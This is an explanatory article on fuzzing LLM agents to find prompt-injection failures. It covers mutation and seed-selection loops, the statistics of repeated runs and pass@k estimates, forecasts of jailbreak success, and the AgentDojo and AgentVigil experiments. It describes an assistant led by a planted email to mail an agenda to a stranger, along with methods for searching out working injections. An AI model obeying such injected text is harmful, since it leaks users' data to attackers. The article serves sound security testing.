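# Feedback-driven fuzzing of LLM agents: mutation, repeated runs and fixed budgets

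## How a fuzzer searches for failures in an LLM agent

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer automatically generates many inputs, runs the software on them and watches for failures. The technique dates from 1990, and for most of its history testers used it on ordinary code such as file parsers and network servers. Since 2025 researchers have also applied it to LLM agents. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools in several steps. A tool is any function that the surrounding program lets the model call, for instance to search the web, open a file or send a message. The fuzzer generates an input, runs the agent and checks whether a suspected failure occurred. It then changes the input and tries again until it has reproduced the failure or used up a fixed budget.

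### A mailbox assistant as the example

An assistant might work on a mailbox with one tool to list the inbox, one to open a message and one to send a message. A user asks it to go through the morning's mail and answer the colleague who wants to know when Thursday's meeting starts. The assistant lists the inbox, opens two messages and sends a reply. This execution, from the request to the last step, is a *run*. The ordered record of its tool calls, with their arguments, results and errors, is the *trace*, which here has four entries: list, open, open, send.

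Now suppose that one of the two messages comes from a stranger and contains a sentence asking the assistant to send the meeting agenda to a second address. The user doesn't want this, but the model receives both the user's request and the stranger's message as text, and may treat the sentence as part of its task. If it does, the trace will contain a second send. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an agent follows an instruction hidden in content it reads. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who cannot change the user's request or look inside the agent. The attacker can only plant content and check afterwards whether it worked, for example by looking in the recipient's inbox.

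A second run on the same mailbox may go differently because the model decides at run time which tool to call and with what arguments. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainFuzzer* that the sequence of calls can vary even when the inputs are similar. The stranger's message therefore has a *trigger probability*, the chance that one run on it ends in the failure. A tester can't observe this probability directly but can estimate it by running the unchanged mailbox repeatedly. If the agenda leaves in four of twenty runs, the *replay rate* is 20%, which is only a rough estimate with so few runs.

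The assistant can also fail without an attacker. If the meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday and the assistant has stored both dates, it may answer with the old one. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer for failures like this, in which every stored record is legitimate but the agent uses the wrong one.

### Classical fuzzing, and what stops working

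In classical fuzzing, a tester supplies a few starting inputs, called *seeds*. The fuzzer picks one, changes it slightly to make a *mutant*, and runs the program on the mutant. If the program crashes or takes an execution path that no earlier input took, the fuzzer adds the mutant to the pool of seeds and picks again. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes these steps and credits the original idea to Miller and colleagues.

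A fuzzer depends mainly on its oracle and its feedback. The *oracle* is the check that decides whether a run showed a failure. A crash is a convenient oracle because anyone can recognise it without knowing what the program is for. *Feedback* is whatever the fuzzer observes in a run and uses to choose what to try next. It is usually branch coverage, a record of which way execution went at each fork in the code. A mutant that takes a new branch has probably made the program do something new, so it makes a good seed even if nothing broke. *Black-box* fuzzers see only inputs and outputs, *greybox* fuzzers also get some light information about the execution, such as coverage, and *white-box* fuzzers analyse the source code in depth. Greybox fuzzing has a strong record on ordinary software. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs that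 the OSS-Fuzz service has found across 1,000 open-source projects.

Little of this transfers to the mailbox assistant unchanged.

Agent fuzzers mostly use a second language model to mutate a seed, because it can rewrite the text and keep it readable. A classical fuzzer flips bits or splices chunks of a file, which would turn an email into gibberish that the agent's model will ignore. Wang and colleagues use simple operators, chosen at random: a small helper model shortens a seed, expands it, rephrases it, crosses it with another seed or writes a new one in a similar style.

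Coverage fails for a different reason. The same lines of the send function execute whether the assistant answers the colleague or mails the agenda to a stranger. The difference comes from the model's output, and no branch in the surrounding code records it. Zhang and colleagues instead use the sequence of tool calls, counting a mutant as interesting if it leads the agent to a new sequence. The fuzzer's designer must then decide how finely to compare sequences. If the fuzzer compares only tool names, it can't distinguish a message to the colleague from one to the stranger, but if it compares every argument, it treats each rewording of a harmless reply as new.

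Other designers read other signals. The fuzzer for AI browsers in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) collects the agent's response text, the time until the failure triggered, changes that the agent made to the page, console messages and network requests, and passes all this as text to the model that writes the next input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, test agents that load installable packages of instructions, and their fuzzer, TrustProbe, measures how close a run came to a *sink*. A sink is an operation in a tool's code that does harm if an attacker controls its input, such as running a command. With $d$ the smallest number of function calls between any point the run reached and the sink, the distance part of a seed's score is

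$$\delta = \frac{10}{(1+d)^k}$$

With the default $k=1$, a run that reaches the sink scores 10, a run that stops one call short scores 5, and one that stops four calls short scores 2. The fuzzer can therefore use the score to measure how close a failed run came to the sink.

A fuzzer also needs an oracle to decide whether a run has failed. An assistant that has just mailed a confidential agenda to a stranger doesn't crash, but finishes normally and reports that the task is complete. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand what would count as evidence of failure and where to look for it, in this case perhaps the outbox of a test mail server. Wang and colleagues put a unique marker string into the content that the attacker controls. Their oracle requires that the run reached the sensitive operation along the expected code path and that the marker appeared in the operation's arguments.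 They then check separately that a harmful effect followed, for example that a test file changed. Meng and colleagues specify the expected answer before the run, along with the stored records that support it and those that no longer do. Both methods take much more work than detecting a crash, and a mistake in the oracle causes errors in the results.

Finally, an agent fuzzer cannot rely on millions of attempts, because each one is slow and costs money. A conventional fuzzer can run a small program thousands of times a second. When Wang and colleagues ran an earlier agent fuzzer, AgentFuzz, on four agents for comparison, it made about 2,425 attempts in 57 hours, or about 85 seconds per attempt if they ran one after another. Each attempt also uses tokens, the units of text by which model providers bill.

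### The loop

With those substitutions, most agent fuzzers search in much the same way. A *campaign* is one pass of the whole procedure under one budget. The *budget* is the limit at which the search stops, and the designer can set it in runs, tool calls, tokens, money or time. Below, a *target* is one failure that the tester wants to see. A *reproduction* is a run in which the oracle confirms that failure, and $k$ is the number of reproductions that one input must produce before it counts.

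```
Given: an agent, a list of targets, starting inputs,
       a budget, a required number k of reproductions

 1. Put the starting inputs in the seed pool.
    Mark every target as open.
 2. If no target is open, or no budget is left: stop and report.
 3. Choose a seed from the pool, by its score.
 4. Change the seed to make a mutant.
 5. Reset the environment, run the agent on the mutant,
    record the trace.
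 6. Subtract the cost from the budget.
 7. Apply the oracle. If it confirms a target, count one
    reproduction for this mutant and this target.
 8. >>> DESIGN DECISION: run the same mutant again
    (if budget is left, go to 5) or leave it (go to 9).
 9. If the mutant has k reproductions of a target, save the
    mutant with its traces and close the target.
10. Update the scores from the feedback. Keep the mutant
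    as a seed if it qualifies.
11. Go to 2.
```

Step 3 has to balance two aims, returning to seeds that have worked and giving the others a chance. Yu and colleagues describe a standard formula for this, known as UCB (upper confidence bound):

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the seed's average reward so far, $N$ the number of iterations so far, $n$ the number of times the fuzzer has picked this seed, and $c$ a constant that sets how much the fuzzer explores. With $c=1$ after 50 iterations, a seed with nine picks and an average reward of 0.6 scores about 1.48. A seed picked once with no reward scores about 1.98, so the fuzzer chooses this less-tried seed over the first. Yu and colleagues warn that the rule can still settle early on one successful seed and its descendants, and they prefer a variant that searches the family tree of mutants.

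Designers disagree more about step 10. GPTFuzzer keeps a mutant only if it succeeded. This is simple, but success is rare at the start of a hard campaign, and Wang and colleagues note that a search guided only by success or failure may become random. They give a bonus to a seed that succeeds on a task where every earlier seed failed. Zhang and colleagues set successful mutants aside and keep the unsuccessful ones that led to a new tool sequence. Meng and colleagues don't use the oracle's verdict in the search at all, and select mutants only by the observed use of memory. I think one advantage of this is that an oracle error then spoils a result without also steering the search towards more inputs that the oracle misclassifies.

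Step 8 is needed because an input's trigger probability can be below 1. Suppose a message makes the assistant leak the agenda in one run out of five. A fuzzer that runs each mutant once will miss the leak four times out of five and may throw away a working input. A second run after a miss makes this less likely, and a second run after a hit checks whether the hit was a fluke. But each repeat uses as much of the budget as trying a new input, and repeats are wasted on an input that never works. In many fuzzers $k$ is 1, so there are no repeats. Zhang and colleagues, for example, run each mutant once and save it if it succeeds. Wu and colleagues accept a prompt as stable only after the agent has followed the intended series of tool calls in five consecutive runs, but when they look for the vulnerability itself, they change the input after each failed attempt. They also compared five runs of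 one input with one run each of five mutants.

### When the search stops

Step 2 covers several stopping rules, and a reported number means something different under each.

A tester looking for one suspected failure can stop at the *first reproduction*. Wu and colleagues do this for each vulnerability, or stop when a fixed budget runs out. A successful campaign produces a working input and shows how much of the budget it took to find. With $k=1$, it doesn't produce a replay rate, so the developer who receives the report may run the same input and not see the failure.

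With a list of goals, the campaign can continue until it has reached every goal at least once. Zhang and colleagues end a campaign when the agent has carried out every injected task on the list, or after 100 runs. The natural measure of success is the share of goals reached. The fuzzer reaches easy goals early and uses the remaining runs on the hard ones, so the average number of runs per goal depends heavily on which goals the tester listed.

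The fuzzer can also run until it exhausts its budget, regardless of what it finds. Wang and colleagues run ten iterations on each of their two benchmarks. Fixing the number of runs suits comparisons, since two fuzzers with the same number have had the same chance to find failures. Under a time limit, though, a slow agent may face fewer attempts than a fast one. TrustProbe, for example, allows each group of paths to a sink eight rounds of mutation or 15 minutes, whichever comes first. If a campaign finds no failures, that shows only that this fuzzer, starting from these seeds, found none within this budget.

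### Where the method came from

The first fuzzers for language models tested single chatbot replies. GPTFuzzer, in 2023, was inspired by AFL, a widely used greybox fuzzer for ordinary programs, but was itself a black-box tool. It started from human-written jailbreak templates (texts meant to get a model past its safety training), had a language model vary them, and used a separate model to judge the replies. Yu and colleagues converted multi-turn templates to a single turn so that each prompt used exactly one query. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), by the same four authors, also combined seed selection and mutation to test chatbots. Agent fuzzers, including AgentVigil and AgentFuzz, arrived in 2025. This was a substantial change, because GPTFuzzer controls the whole prompt and reads one answer, whereas someone testing for indirect injection controls one email among many and has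 to wait for a task of several steps to finish.

### Fuzzing agents and fuzzing with language models

A second line of research with a confusingly similar name uses language models to help generate inputs for testing ordinary programs. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) compares how prompts with zero, one and three worked examples affect the quality of mutations, and code coverage is among its measures. *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback* (2025) also concerns bugs in conventional software. Coverage still makes sense for these programs because their code determines the behaviour under test.

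The two lines of work overlap because most agent fuzzers also use a language model to write mutants. In TrustProbe's main experiment, one model, deepseek-v4-flash, ran the agents under test, wrote the seeds, scored the runs and revised the inputs. The two lines differ in whether the language model, which is unpredictable, is itself under test. If it only writes the inputs, a tester can save the file that crashed a parser and will usually see the same crash on the next run. A saved input is less reliable when the model is under test, because the failure may not happen again.

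## What probability theory says about retrying and stopping

A tester can use a few standard probability formulas to work out how many runs are needed to see a failure and what it means when none appears. The formulas assume that every run uses the same input, with trigger probability $p$, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the next. Agent tests can easily break the independence assumption, but the formulas are simplest with it.

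### Runs until the first hit

Call a run a *hit* if the oracle fires and a *miss* if it doesn't. One run misses with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent runs all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one hit in } n \text{ runs}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose one message makes the mailbox assistant leak the agenda in one run out of five ($p=0.2$), and another in one run out of a hundred ($p=0.01$). In 20 runs, the first message causes at least one leak with probability 98.8%, and the second with probability 18.2%.

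A tester who only wants to see the failure once can stop at the first hit. Let $K$ be the most runs that the budget allows. Run number $j+1$ takes place only if the first $j$ runs all missed, which has probability $(1-p)^j$. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of runs:

$$E = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(1-p)^j = \frac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}$$

| | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one hit in 20 runs | 98.8% | 18.2% |
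| Expected runs, stopping at the first hit or after 20 | 4.9 | 18.2 |
| Average runs in the searches that found a hit | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| Expected runs with no cap | 5 | 100 |
| Runs needed for a 95% chance of a hit | 14 | 299 |

A search for the rare failure uses, on average, less than four times as many runs as a search for the common one, but more than four in five searches for the rare failure find nothing. Dividing the expected runs per search by the chance of a hit gives $1/p$ for any cap $K$, so over many searches the average is 5 runs per hit for the common failure and 100 for the rare one. Lowering the cap doesn't change these averages. It only frees runs for other inputs, which helps if those inputs are more promising.

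The averages over successful searches are even more misleading, because the cap excludes every search that would have needed more than 20 runs. A table that gives only the average runs to success can make a failure that occurs once in 100 runs look like one that occurs once in 10.

The tester can't reliably estimate $p$ from the run where testing stopped either. If $T$ is the number of the run with the first hit, the estimate $1/T$ is too high on average because lucky early hits pull it upwards. A first hit on run 3, for example, gives an estimate of one in three. With no cap on runs, the average of $1/T$ is $\frac{p}{1-p}\ln\frac{1}{p}$, which is 40% for the message with $p=0.2$ and 4.7% for the one with $p=0.01$. To estimate $p$, the tester should rerun the saved input a fixed number of times and exclude the run that discovered it.

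### What a failed search proves

Suppose 100 independent runs of one message all miss. This doesn't show that $p$ is zero, but it does make large values implausible. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which so many misses would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is 2.95% after $n=100$ misses, 13.9% after 20 and 45% after five. Whether 3% is low enough depends on whether an attacker can retry. If $p$ were 3%, an attacker who sent the same message to 100 mailboxes would succeed at least once with probability 95%.

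The "plus or minus" margin is useless when every run misses or every run hits. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that the standard error estimated from the data is then zero, although the true probability need not be 0 or 1.

The 3% bound also applies only to the message that the tester ran. If a fuzzer runs 100 different mutants once each and they all miss, the upper bound for each mutant is 95%. If the mutants are independent draws from a generator that never changes, the 3% bound applies to the average trigger probability of the generator's mutants. Some mutants could still work every time. If 2% did, 100 draws would miss all of them with probability 13%. No number of misses gives evidence about inputs that the generator can't write, such as a calendar invitation when it writes only emails.

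Testers of ordinary software have the same problem. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), practitioners ask, among other things, what a campaign guarantees when it exposes no bugs and when it is safe to stop. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the chance that the next input will show something new, as ecologists estimate how many species they have yet to see. It uses the Good-Turing estimator, which in its simplest form divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. If nine tool sequences have each appeared once in 100 runs of the mailbox assistant, the chance that the next run shows a new sequence is about 9%.

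*STADS* gives an example in which an estimate of this kind was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours of fuzzing an ordinary program. A campaign of 100 agent runs can't support an estimate that small, since one tool sequence seen only once already makes it 1%. A new tool sequence may also be harmless, so the estimate is a better guide to whether exploration is still going on than to the remaining risk.

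### Five successes in five runs

Some testers accept a finding only after it has worked five times in a row, as Wu and colleagues do in ChainFuzzer when they check whether prompts are stable. An input that works with probability $p$ on each independent run passes this test with probability $p^5$, which is 77% at $p=0.95$, 33% at $p=0.8$ and 3% at $p=0.5$.

So the rule rejects a message that leaks the agenda in four runs out of five about two times in three. That is reasonable if the tester needs a dependable input for later experiments, but it makes the rule a poor way to decide whether a vulnerability exists, since nobody would want to deploy an assistant that leaks half the time. The rule needs few runs to reject weak inputs if the tester stops at the first miss. An input with $p=0.5$ then uses about 1.9 runs on average, by the formula for stopped searches with hits and misses swapped.

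An input that passes with five hits in five runs may still fail to trigger almost half the time, because the one-sided 95% lower bound on its hit probability $p$ solves $p^5=0.05$, which gives $p\approx0.55$. Raising the lower bound to 0.9 would take 29 hits in 29 runs.

If the tester can keep trying for up to 30 runs until five consecutive hits occur, an input with $p=0.5$ passes about 37% of the time instead of 3%, and the lower bound after a pass falls from 0.55 to about 0.31. If the five hits needn't be consecutive, almost every input with $p=0.5$ passes, and so do about three quarters of those with $p=0.2$. "Reproduced five times" therefore means little unless the tester also gives the number of runs and says whether the hits had to be consecutive.

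### Working every time and working at least once

A tester who has already recorded $n$ runs of an input, $c$ of them hits, can estimate the chance that $k$ new runs would all hit without making them. The estimator is the share of all possible selections of $k$ recorded runs that contain only hits:

$$\widehat{P}(\text{all } k \text{ hit}) = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{P}(\text{at least one of } k \text{ hits}) = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

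Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the true values $p^k$ and $1-(1-p)^k$ over many repetitions of the experiment. Benchmark papers usually write pass^k for the probability that all $k$ runs succeed and pass@k for the probability that at least one does. The two can differ widely. With 16 hits in 20 runs and $k=5$, the estimate for all five is 28%, but the estimate for at least one is 100%, because only four runs missed and any five must therefore include a hit. With 4 hits in 20 runs, the estimates are 0% and 72%.

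A simpler method inserts the observed rate $c/n$ into $p^k$. For 16 hits in 20, this gives 33% instead of 28%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates on average, because $p^k$ curves upwards, so chance fluctuations in the observed rate raise the average result. The curve for the probability of at least one hit bends the other way, so the method underestimates it on average. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) demonstrates this underestimate in simulations.

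An unbiased estimate needs at least $k$ recorded runs, whatever the formula. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives this limit from a theorem of Kolmogorov's, by which $n$ runs allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials in $p$ of degree $n$ or less. Even with enough runs, the unbiased estimate of the probability that all $k$ runs are hits is zero whenever $c<k$. For this reason *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business agents with 20 runs per task, reports the biased estimate, which still distinguishes a task with four hits from a task with none.

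*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark for agents, keeps the unbiased estimator with five runs per task. At $k=5$ the estimator can only be 0 or 1 for each task, so it becomes the five-of-five rule. The meaning of the score also depends on what counts as success. In DUMA-Bench, success means that the agent stayed secure, so one minus the all-$k$ score is the chance that the attack works at least once in $k$ runs.

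The formulas also give wrong results if $n$ counts something other than runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) constructs two coding agents that each submit one program and pass 40% of its unit tests, the first with 4 of 10 and the second with 2 of 5. Counting each test as an attempt gives an estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts of 97.6% for the first agent and 100% for the second, although each made only one attempt. An agent tester would make the same mistake by counting several oracle checks within one run as separate runs.

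### Why an average rate doesn't extrapolate

So far, $p$ has been the trigger probability of a single input. Test reports usually give an average over many inputs, and putting that average into $1-(1-p)^n$ can give a misleading result. The following example compares three sets of inputs, each with an average trigger probability of 10%. The tester runs every input 20 times.

- If every input has $p=0.1$, about 88% of the inputs hit at least once.
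- If half have $p=0.2$ and the other half never work, about 49% do.
- If one input in ten always works and the rest never do, the figure is 10%, and no further runs will change it.

Putting the average into the formula gives 88% in all three cases. This is correct only when the inputs are equally hard. Otherwise it is too high, because the easy inputs hit early and their further hits add nothing.

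When $p$ varies across inputs, the shape of the curve changes too. For any one input, the chance of having seen no hit shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. The average over all inputs shrinks more slowly, because the inputs still without a hit after many runs are mostly those with very small $p$. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the rate for large $k$. If the density of inputs near $p=0$ behaves like $p^{\alpha-1}$, the share without a hit after $k$ runs falls roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, quadrupling the number of runs only halves that share.

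The number of inputs also limits precision, however often the tester repeats each one. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of an average rate over $M$ inputs with $N$ runs each into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{NM}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of $p$ between inputs. More runs reduce only the term containing $N$. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, their standard error for the average was 0.073, whereas treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025. The larger figure is the right one for generalising to tasks outside the test set.

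### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

A forecast for many attempts therefore has to estimate how $p$ varies between inputs. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated this variation for chatbot jailbreaks, testing single replies rather than agents with tools. In each attempt, an attacker program wrote a prompt for a harmful request, a victim model answered, and a judge model classified whether the answer complied. They aimed to estimate ASR@$N$, the share of requests for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds.

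They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Averaging the chance of $N$ misses over this distribution gives

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

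where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This is the power law again, with $\alpha$ setting how fast the remaining requests fall.

In the main version of the method, the tester makes $n$ attempts at every request and counts the successes. The tester then finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ under which these counts are most likely. This step allows for the fact that a rate observed in few attempts is itself uncertain. Finally, the forecast starts from the measured ASR@$n$ and uses only $\hat\alpha$, the fitted value of $\alpha$, to extend it:

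$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

Suppose that 100 attempts per request have broken 75% of the requests, and that $\hat\alpha=0.37$, the fitted value for one of the study's combinations. The share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts per request should be $25\%\times0.1^{0.37}$, or about 10.7%, so the forecast is that about 89% of the requests will be broken.

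To check such forecasts, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests. They did this for three attackers, two victim models and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. From these records they drew 100 attempts per request, forecast ASR@1000 and compared it with the value from the full data, repeating the procedure five times. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points. For comparison, they put each request's observed rate into $1-(1-p)^N$ and averaged over the requests, which was off by 12.04 points. This simple method treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable for ever. (The paper's introduction gives the error as 1.25 points, but the 12 individual errors average 1.66.)

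Comparing attackers at a single budget can mislead. In the same data, an attacker that randomly scrambles and capitalises letters did worse against GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt than one trained to write adversarial suffixes, but it was ahead by the 15th attempt. The method can also estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a target success rate. For a target of 95%, it predicted 466 attempts where the true number was 484, 382 where it was 320, and 197 where it was 223.

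The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in only 9 of the 12 combinations, and the worst forecast, 6.05 points too low, came from a combination with only a marginal fit. Most of the other errors were also underestimates, which are worse than overestimates in a safety test. The Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually breaks, but some goals may be impossible for an agent, for example because it has no tool that can delete files. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that treats a fixed share of requests as unbreakable, which seems a better starting point for agents.

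*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already used the Beta model for repeated attempts at coding and maths problems. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fitted it directly to success counts, because the usual method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the measured curve treats points computed from the same attempts as independent. That method can also extrapolate from an early part of the curve that doesn't reflect its long-run trend.

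Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that any such forecast depends on its assumed distribution. With $n$ attempts per problem, the success counts determine only the first $n$ moments of the distribution of $p$ (the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^n$). Distributions with the same first $n$ moments can predict different success rates beyond $n$ attempts, and testing more problems with $n$ attempts each generally doesn't help tell them apart. For one set of maths problems, the results of 16 attempts per problem were consistent with anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The full data gave 3.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

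They also found a case where the Beta model fails badly. In a set of 127 school maths problems, one had a success rate of 13 in 10,000 and all the others were above 20%. The model's forecast for the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts was more than 85 times lower than even the bottom of the 95% range for the true value. A smooth curve fitted to 126 easy problems gives little probability to a very hard one. An agent with many common failures and one rare, serious one would produce the same pattern of counts.

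Forecasting from 100 attempts to 1,000 is reasonable when the curve fits well and the tester has checked it on held-out runs, but a forecast from only five attempts mostly reflects the choice of curve. Even 100 attempts per input can take a long time with agents. AgentFuzz took 85 seconds per attempt in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, so 100 runs on each of 159 inputs would take almost 16 days if run one after another.

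### When runs are not independent

Runs that share state are the most obvious problem. If the tester doesn't reset the mailbox, the agenda from the last run is still in the outbox and the oracle may report a hit from old evidence, so five hits in a row can be one hit counted five times. The assistant may also have stored a note that changes what it does next.

Repeated runs can also be too similar to add much evidence. Aleksandrov and colleagues run their agents with deterministic settings, so the variation comes from a simulated user, whose randomness they set to one of three levels. At the lowest level, five runs may be nearly identical, and five passes would then be little better evidence than one. Runs can also differ too much, if $p$ changes during the test. Singh and Singh note that a new prompt, limit, parser or scorer changes the probability being measured, and an unannounced model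 update by the provider would presumably do the same.

Near-duplicate mutants lower the chance of at least one hit, even in a clean environment. Suppose a fuzzer writes 20 rewordings of one idea, and the idea has a 20% chance of working on this agent in every wording and an 80% chance of working in none. The chance of at least one hit is 20%. With 20 unrelated ideas, each with the same 20% chance, it would be 98.8%. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so the tester can't use it to distinguish them.

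A feedback-driven fuzzer breaks independence on purpose, since it chooses each input in the light of earlier runs. If $p_t$ is the chance that run $t$ hits after all earlier runs have missed, the chance of at least one hit becomes

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_t)$$

If $p_t$ starts at 1% and feedback raises it by one percentage point per run, the probability of at least one success in 20 runs is 90%, compared with 18.2% if $p_t$ stays at 1%. But $p_t$ can also fall if the fuzzer gets stuck on a bad seed. Testers can't know in advance which will happen, and the Beta forecasts don't cover either case, because Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreak prompting and other methods in which an attempt depends on earlier ones.

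The simple formulas apply again if the tester treats a whole campaign as one trial. Each campaign has to start from the same seeds, with a fresh environment and no memory of earlier campaigns. $p$ is then the chance that a campaign reaches the target within its budget. If 20 campaigns all miss the target, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is 14%. At 100 runs per campaign, getting that bound takes 2,000 runs.

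## Experiments on simulated agent tasks

A tester who treats a whole campaign as one trial needs an environment that starts in the same state every time and an oracle that returns the same result for the same evidence. Simulated benchmarks provide both. Their mailboxes, bank accounts and web shops exist only in software, so an agent can repeatedly send money to a stranger and the tester can reset the account after each run. The main experiments with AgentVigil and VeriGrey both use one such benchmark, AgentDojo.

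### AgentDojo as a test bed

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four simulated environments in *AgentDojo*: an office workspace (email, a calendar and a cloud drive), a Slack account for team messages, a travel agency and a bank. Each holds invented records that the agent reads and changes through tools. A *user task* is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill. An *injection task* is the attacker's goal, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The test cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

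| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In AgentDojo, the attacker's text goes into placeholders in the data, for instance in the body of an email. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, which helps the tester put the text where the agent will look. Success rates on AgentDojo therefore apply to cases where the agent reads the attacker's text, which a real attacker would first have to arrange.

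The oracle for each goal is a short program that inspects the environment after the run, for example to check whether the money arrived. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Their programs avoid this problem but give no credit for partial success. One travel goal required both a booking and an email, and GPT-4o often did only one, so its success rate on that goal was 0%.

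Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, normally tested with one fixed attack text. They also report results using whichever of four fixed texts works best on each task, which raised the success rate by another 10% without any search. A fuzzer gets the same benefit just by trying many inputs, so its lead over a single fixed text overstates how much its feedback contributes.

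The benchmark has grown since 2024 and is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs. It also describes a useful control, in which the agent is given each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task when asked directly, a fuzzer's failure to reach the goal doesn't show that the agent resisted. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through the same four environments.

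### How AgentVigil searches

Wang and colleagues released AgentVigil in May 2025 and published it at the EMNLP conference that November. It searches for message templates with gaps for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the fuzzer can try one template on many pairs of tasks and goals.

The search begins with a corpus of templates that Wang and colleagues collected from earlier research, online sources and their own ideas. The fuzzer tests these to get starting scores. It then repeatedly selects a seed, applies one of the five rewriting operations described earlier and tests the mutant on a sample of pairs. If the mutant succeeds on $s$ of the $m$ sampled pairs, and $b$ of those successes are on pairs that no earlier template had broken, its score is

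$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{m} + C\,\frac{b}{m}$$

where $C$ sets the size of the bonus for new pairs. With $C=1$, a mutant that breaks 20 of 36 pairs, three of them for the first time, scores 0.64. A mutant that breaks 22 pairs, all of them broken before, scores 0.61. The bonus makes the first mutant the better seed even though it succeeded less often.

To select the next seed, AgentVigil computes an upper confidence bound for every seed in the pool:

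$$\text{UCB}_i = \text{score}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V+1)}{v_i+\varepsilon}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the number of visits to seed $i$, $V$ is the total for all seeds, $c$ sets the amount of exploration and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula differs from GPTFuzzer's in two ways. Its first term is the seed's own score instead of an average over all the times the fuzzer picked it. Also, a seed gains a visit whenever the fuzzer tests one of its descendants, including mutants of its mutants, so the bonus shrinks for a whole branch of the family tree as the fuzzer explores it.

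The following example uses $c=0.3$, $V=40$ and $\varepsilon=1$.

| Seed | Score | Visits | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 12 | 0.860 |
| B | 0.55 | 2 | 0.884 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.878 |

The fuzzer picks B, although A has the best score. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.01, the bonus for C would be almost 6 and C would win easily. Each mutation adds a seed with no visits, so a very small $\varepsilon$ would keep the search from ever returning to an older seed.

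### AgentVigil's budget

Wang and colleagues ran 30 mutants on AgentDojo, in ten rounds of three, and 100 on VWA-adv, in ten rounds of ten. VWA-adv is a benchmark of attacks on agents that use simulated websites. The researchers split the tasks at random, using 142 AgentDojo pairs for the search and keeping 173 for a later test. For VWA-adv, they used 99 for the search and kept 100 for the test.

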